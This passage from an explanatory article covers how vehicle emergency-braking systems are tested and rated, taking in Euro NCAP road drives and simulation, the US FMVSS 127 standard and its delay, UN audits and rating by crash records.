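Testers also have to set the limits of the range carefully. Palao and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP restricted the possible impact locations in its emergency lane-keeping tests so that the time to collision was less than three seconds when the car crossed the lane line. Wider limits would have rewarded cars for reacting to vehicles that were still far away, which could have made needless interventions more common.

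### Long drives on public roads

Euro NCAP already checks speed-sign recognition on public roads. It plans to extend road drives to other driver assistance systems in 2029, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions.

These drives will reveal little about emergency braking, because emergencies are so rare. In the earlier imaginary example, 100,000 cars would have 1,000 collisions a year without AEB. If each car covers 12,000 km a year, that is one potential collision every 1.2 million km, so a 2,000 km test drive has about a 1 in 600 chance of including one. Such a drive would usually include no needless braking either. The less sensitive system in that example brakes needlessly about once every 120,000 km, so the chance of seeing it do so is roughly 1 in 60.

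Road tests worked well for diesel emissions because a car pollutes on every kilometre. They should also work for misread signs, harsh steering corrections and mistaken attention warnings, which a driver may encounter many times a day. Track tests measure these nuisances poorly, so road drives would add useful information even if they can't replace staged emergencies.

Traffic and weather make road drives hard to repeat. A car driven through heavy rain and roadworks may do worse than a rival driven on a clear day. Euro NCAP could make conditions more similar by driving several cars along the same route on the same day. It would also have to change its routes regularly, since a carmaker that knew them could check every sign in advance.

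### Simulation, and who checks it

Simulation can cover far more conditions than track tests. Ten car speeds, seven impact locations, five walking speeds, four kinds of lighting and ten arrangements of clutter make 14,000 combinations for a single scenario. Even at a brisk ten track runs an hour, testing them all would take 35 forty-hour weeks. A computer could simulate them in much less time.

It is hard to know whether the simulated car behaves like the real one. Under the 2026 rules, carmakers run the simulations and Euro NCAP compares a sample with track results. But a simulation that matches the car on an empty track may still be inaccurate on a cluttered street. Euro NCAP should therefore make some of the comparisons among bollards and parked cars, or in the dark, where the simulation is most likely to be wrong.

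Testers could also run the simulations themselves. *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, by WISE Lab, a Canadian university research group, recreates many of Euro NCAP's 2026 frontal scenarios in a traffic simulator that can be linked to an outside vehicle model. Outsiders can therefore simulate these scenarios, but they don't have the software that controls a production car. A carmaker could supply that software in a form that lets testers run secret scenarios without seeing the code. Testers would also need to check that customers' cars run the same software.

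Simulation may also become harder to check. Palao and colleagues expect future systems to use AI that doesn't always respond the same way to the same situation. Simulating each combination once would then not be enough, and neither would a single track run.

### Scenarios from crash videos

Secret test points don't help if the test leaves out a whole kind of crash. In a 2026 conference paper on adapting Euro NCAP's intersection tests to North America, Krzysztof Czarnecki used public crash videos to look for such gaps. WISE Lab has added three of the resulting scenarios to its simulations. In two, closely packed vehicles hide a car crossing the junction from one side or the other. In the third, a car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle hidden behind other traffic in its own lane.

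Hidden vehicles can make a crash physically unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 60 km/h while another crosses at 50 km/h. To avoid the impact, the first car must start braking hard at least 0.93 seconds beforehand, and in that time the second car covers 12.9 m. If the second car only becomes visible 6 m from the first car's path, no AEB system can stop the first car in time. It could stop only from about 28 km/h or less. Testers would have to choose speeds at which a good system can succeed, or give points for slowing down before a blind junction.

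Public videos aren't a random sample, because people are more likely to post dramatic crashes and because some roads have more cameras than others. They are better for discovering how crashes happen than for estimating how often they happen. The VERDAS project avoided some of this bias by starting from crash records, but many of those lack video.

A rating body could also use new videos to change some scenarios every year, which would leave carmakers less time to tune their cars to each one. But buyers could no longer easily compare this year's stars with last year's.

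### A US law that covers a range of speeds

The United States put a declared range of test speeds into law in May 2024, when NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), sets out the tests. For a stationary vehicle ahead, NHTSA can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and any speed from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver does. The car must not touch the target.

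Another test uses a vehicle that brakes ahead. Both vehicles travel at exactly 50 or 80 km/h, but NHTSA can choose any gap from 12 to 40 m and any braking force from 0.3 to 0.5 g. At 80 km/h, a car that didn't react would hit the one ahead after

√(2 × 12 / 4.9) ≈ 2.2 seconds in the hardest case

√(2 × 40 / 2.94) ≈ 5.2 seconds in the easiest case

A carmaker can't meet this requirement by preparing for one gap.

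The standard also makes it hard for software to recognise a test. With a stationary target, testers can drive the car at any speed, in any direction and on any surface until five seconds before the expected impact. They can use any warning setting available to the driver, while Euro NCAP uses the middle one. Carmakers are not allowed to give ordinary drivers a switch that simply turns AEB off, with some exceptions, such as when the car is towing.

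The test surroundings are still simpler than real roads. NHTSA tests on a dry, straight track with no rain or fog and no stray objects within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, so a system that struggles with street clutter could pass. The tests also stop at 100 km/h, although AEB must operate at up to 145 km/h, so a car that brakes only weakly at 130 km/h could pass.

A carmaker that breaks a federal standard may have to recall its cars, which usually costs far more than losing a star. In Lazear's model, a large penalty can make carmakers prepare for the whole range of speeds even if NHTSA tests only a few. US law requires safety standards to be objective, so NHTSA can't keep the requirement secret, but it doesn't have to reveal which speed it will test.

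### The dispute over a single failure

Many carmakers and suppliers objected to NHTSA's plan to allow no failed runs. They wanted repeat tests, and several supported the rule in NHTSA's older rating tests, which required a car to pass five runs out of seven. The suppliers' association MEMA said no two runs have exactly the same conditions, so even a good system can't always achieve its best result.

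In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA rejected repeat test runs. It argued that a mature system should not fail in ideal conditions, and said results varied in its own tests because no carmaker had yet designed a system for the new standard.

Under the five-out-of-seven rule, a system that collides with the target in one run out of five would still pass about 85% of the time. But if no failures were allowed, a system that succeeds in 99% of runs would have only a 37% chance of passing a 100-run test. Carmakers would need a large safety margin, and might get it by making the system brake more readily, which could increase needless braking.

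The standard was achievable when NHTSA issued it, but few cars came close to meeting it. IIHS told NHTSA that 33 of 194 pedestrian systems from model year 2023 avoided the dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 avoided it in every nighttime test. When NHTSA ran its own pedestrian tests on six cars from that model year, at least one car passed them all.

NHTSA also included two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used at roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked vehicles. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, objected that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test of this kind. NHTSA acknowledged that the two tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them because both situations had caused problems for earlier systems. The tests set a useful minimum, though a car that passes them could still brake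 needlessly in other situations.

### Why the US rule may not take effect until 2031

The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. The association's president, John Bozzella, had said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

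On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light in early tests, but gives no figures. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA completes the change.

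The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA's test results support giving carmakers some help with the hardest conditions, but they don't justify delaying the easier requirements too. NHTSA could have kept the 2029 deadline for daylight and lower speeds.

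Under the new deadline, full compliance would come more than seven years after the rule, while Euro NCAP revises its tests every three years. Van Ratingen told WardsAuto that NHTSA is "hamstrung" because its decisions have to go through Congress, but that doesn't explain this delay well. Congress ordered the rule in 2021, and NHTSA itself proposed the extension after carmakers had sued and a new administration had taken office.

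### Audits and reports after sale

Under UN vehicle rules, which apply in Europe and Japan but not in the United States, authorities also examine how carmakers develop their systems. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping, which lets the driver stop watching the road in limited conditions. For both, the approval authority tests the car and audits the carmaker's safety processes and evidence. The carmaker must also monitor its cars after sale and report safety-critical events.

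An audit can find problems that no track test would reveal. At Daihatsu, for example, an auditor who compared the official forms with the original data might have noticed the false entries. But an auditor sees mostly what the carmaker has recorded, and a determined cheat can invent records. Carmakers can also choose which country's authority approves a car, which gives them a reason to avoid strict authorities.

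Reports from cars on the road can reveal failures too rare for any test to catch. But a carmaker whose cars record every hard braking event will report more problems, and so look worse, than one whose cars record few, even if its system is safer. Regulators would need to define the events precisely and check the reports against police or insurance records. The reports also go to authorities, so they don't help buyers compare cars unless someone publishes them.

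A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 152, covers ordinary AEB and allows some repeat runs. It also includes tests for needless braking on curves and in turns. NHTSA agreed that these situations were relevant but didn't add them to its own standard.

Software updates are a problem for every kind of test, because a carmaker can change how a car brakes after the test. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to control their updates and to tell the approval authority about changes that affect the approval. A rating body could go further by borrowing a few customers' cars each year and repeating some tests with the current software. This would catch a carmaker that made the braking less sensitive after the car was rated.

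### Could crash records replace the tests?

A rating based on real crashes would be the hardest to game, since tuning a car to a test track wouldn't improve its score. The main obstacle is the number of crashes needed to show a difference in safety between two models.

Suppose one model's true crash rate is 20% lower than another's, and both cover the same distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many crashes in the worse model:

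(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.8) / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 354

The next table shows how long that would take for a model that sells 100,000 cars every year. The crash rates are illustrative round figures, and the calculation doesn't subtract scrapped cars.

| Event | Assumed rate per 1,000 cars a year | Car-years needed for each model | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 5 | 71,000 | 1.2 years |
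| Injuring a pedestrian | 0.25 | 1.4 million | 5.3 years |
| Death of the driver | 0.04 | 8.9 million | 13.3 years |

Crash records could rate a popular car for rear-end collisions while it was still on sale, but results for pedestrian crashes would usually arrive after the next redesign, too late to help its buyers. Most models sell fewer than 100,000 a year in any one country, which would make comparisons hard, and differences between drivers would make them harder. Because of updates, one model's record may also combine several versions of its software.

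Insurance claims include many minor crashes that the police never hear about, so they provide larger samples than police records. But they also reflect repair costs. A car with an expensive radar in its bumper could have fewer collisions and still cost insurers more, so a rating should measure the number of claims separately from their cost.

Crash records could be more useful for rating the tests than for rating individual cars. PARTS could compare crash rates by score on a single scenario, as well as by IIHS grade. If the score didn't predict crash rates, the rating body could replace that scenario or give it fewer points. This would still take years, and researchers would need to know which cars had which systems and software. But carmakers would have less reason to tune for tests that don't predict crashes, because those tests would gradually lose their points.
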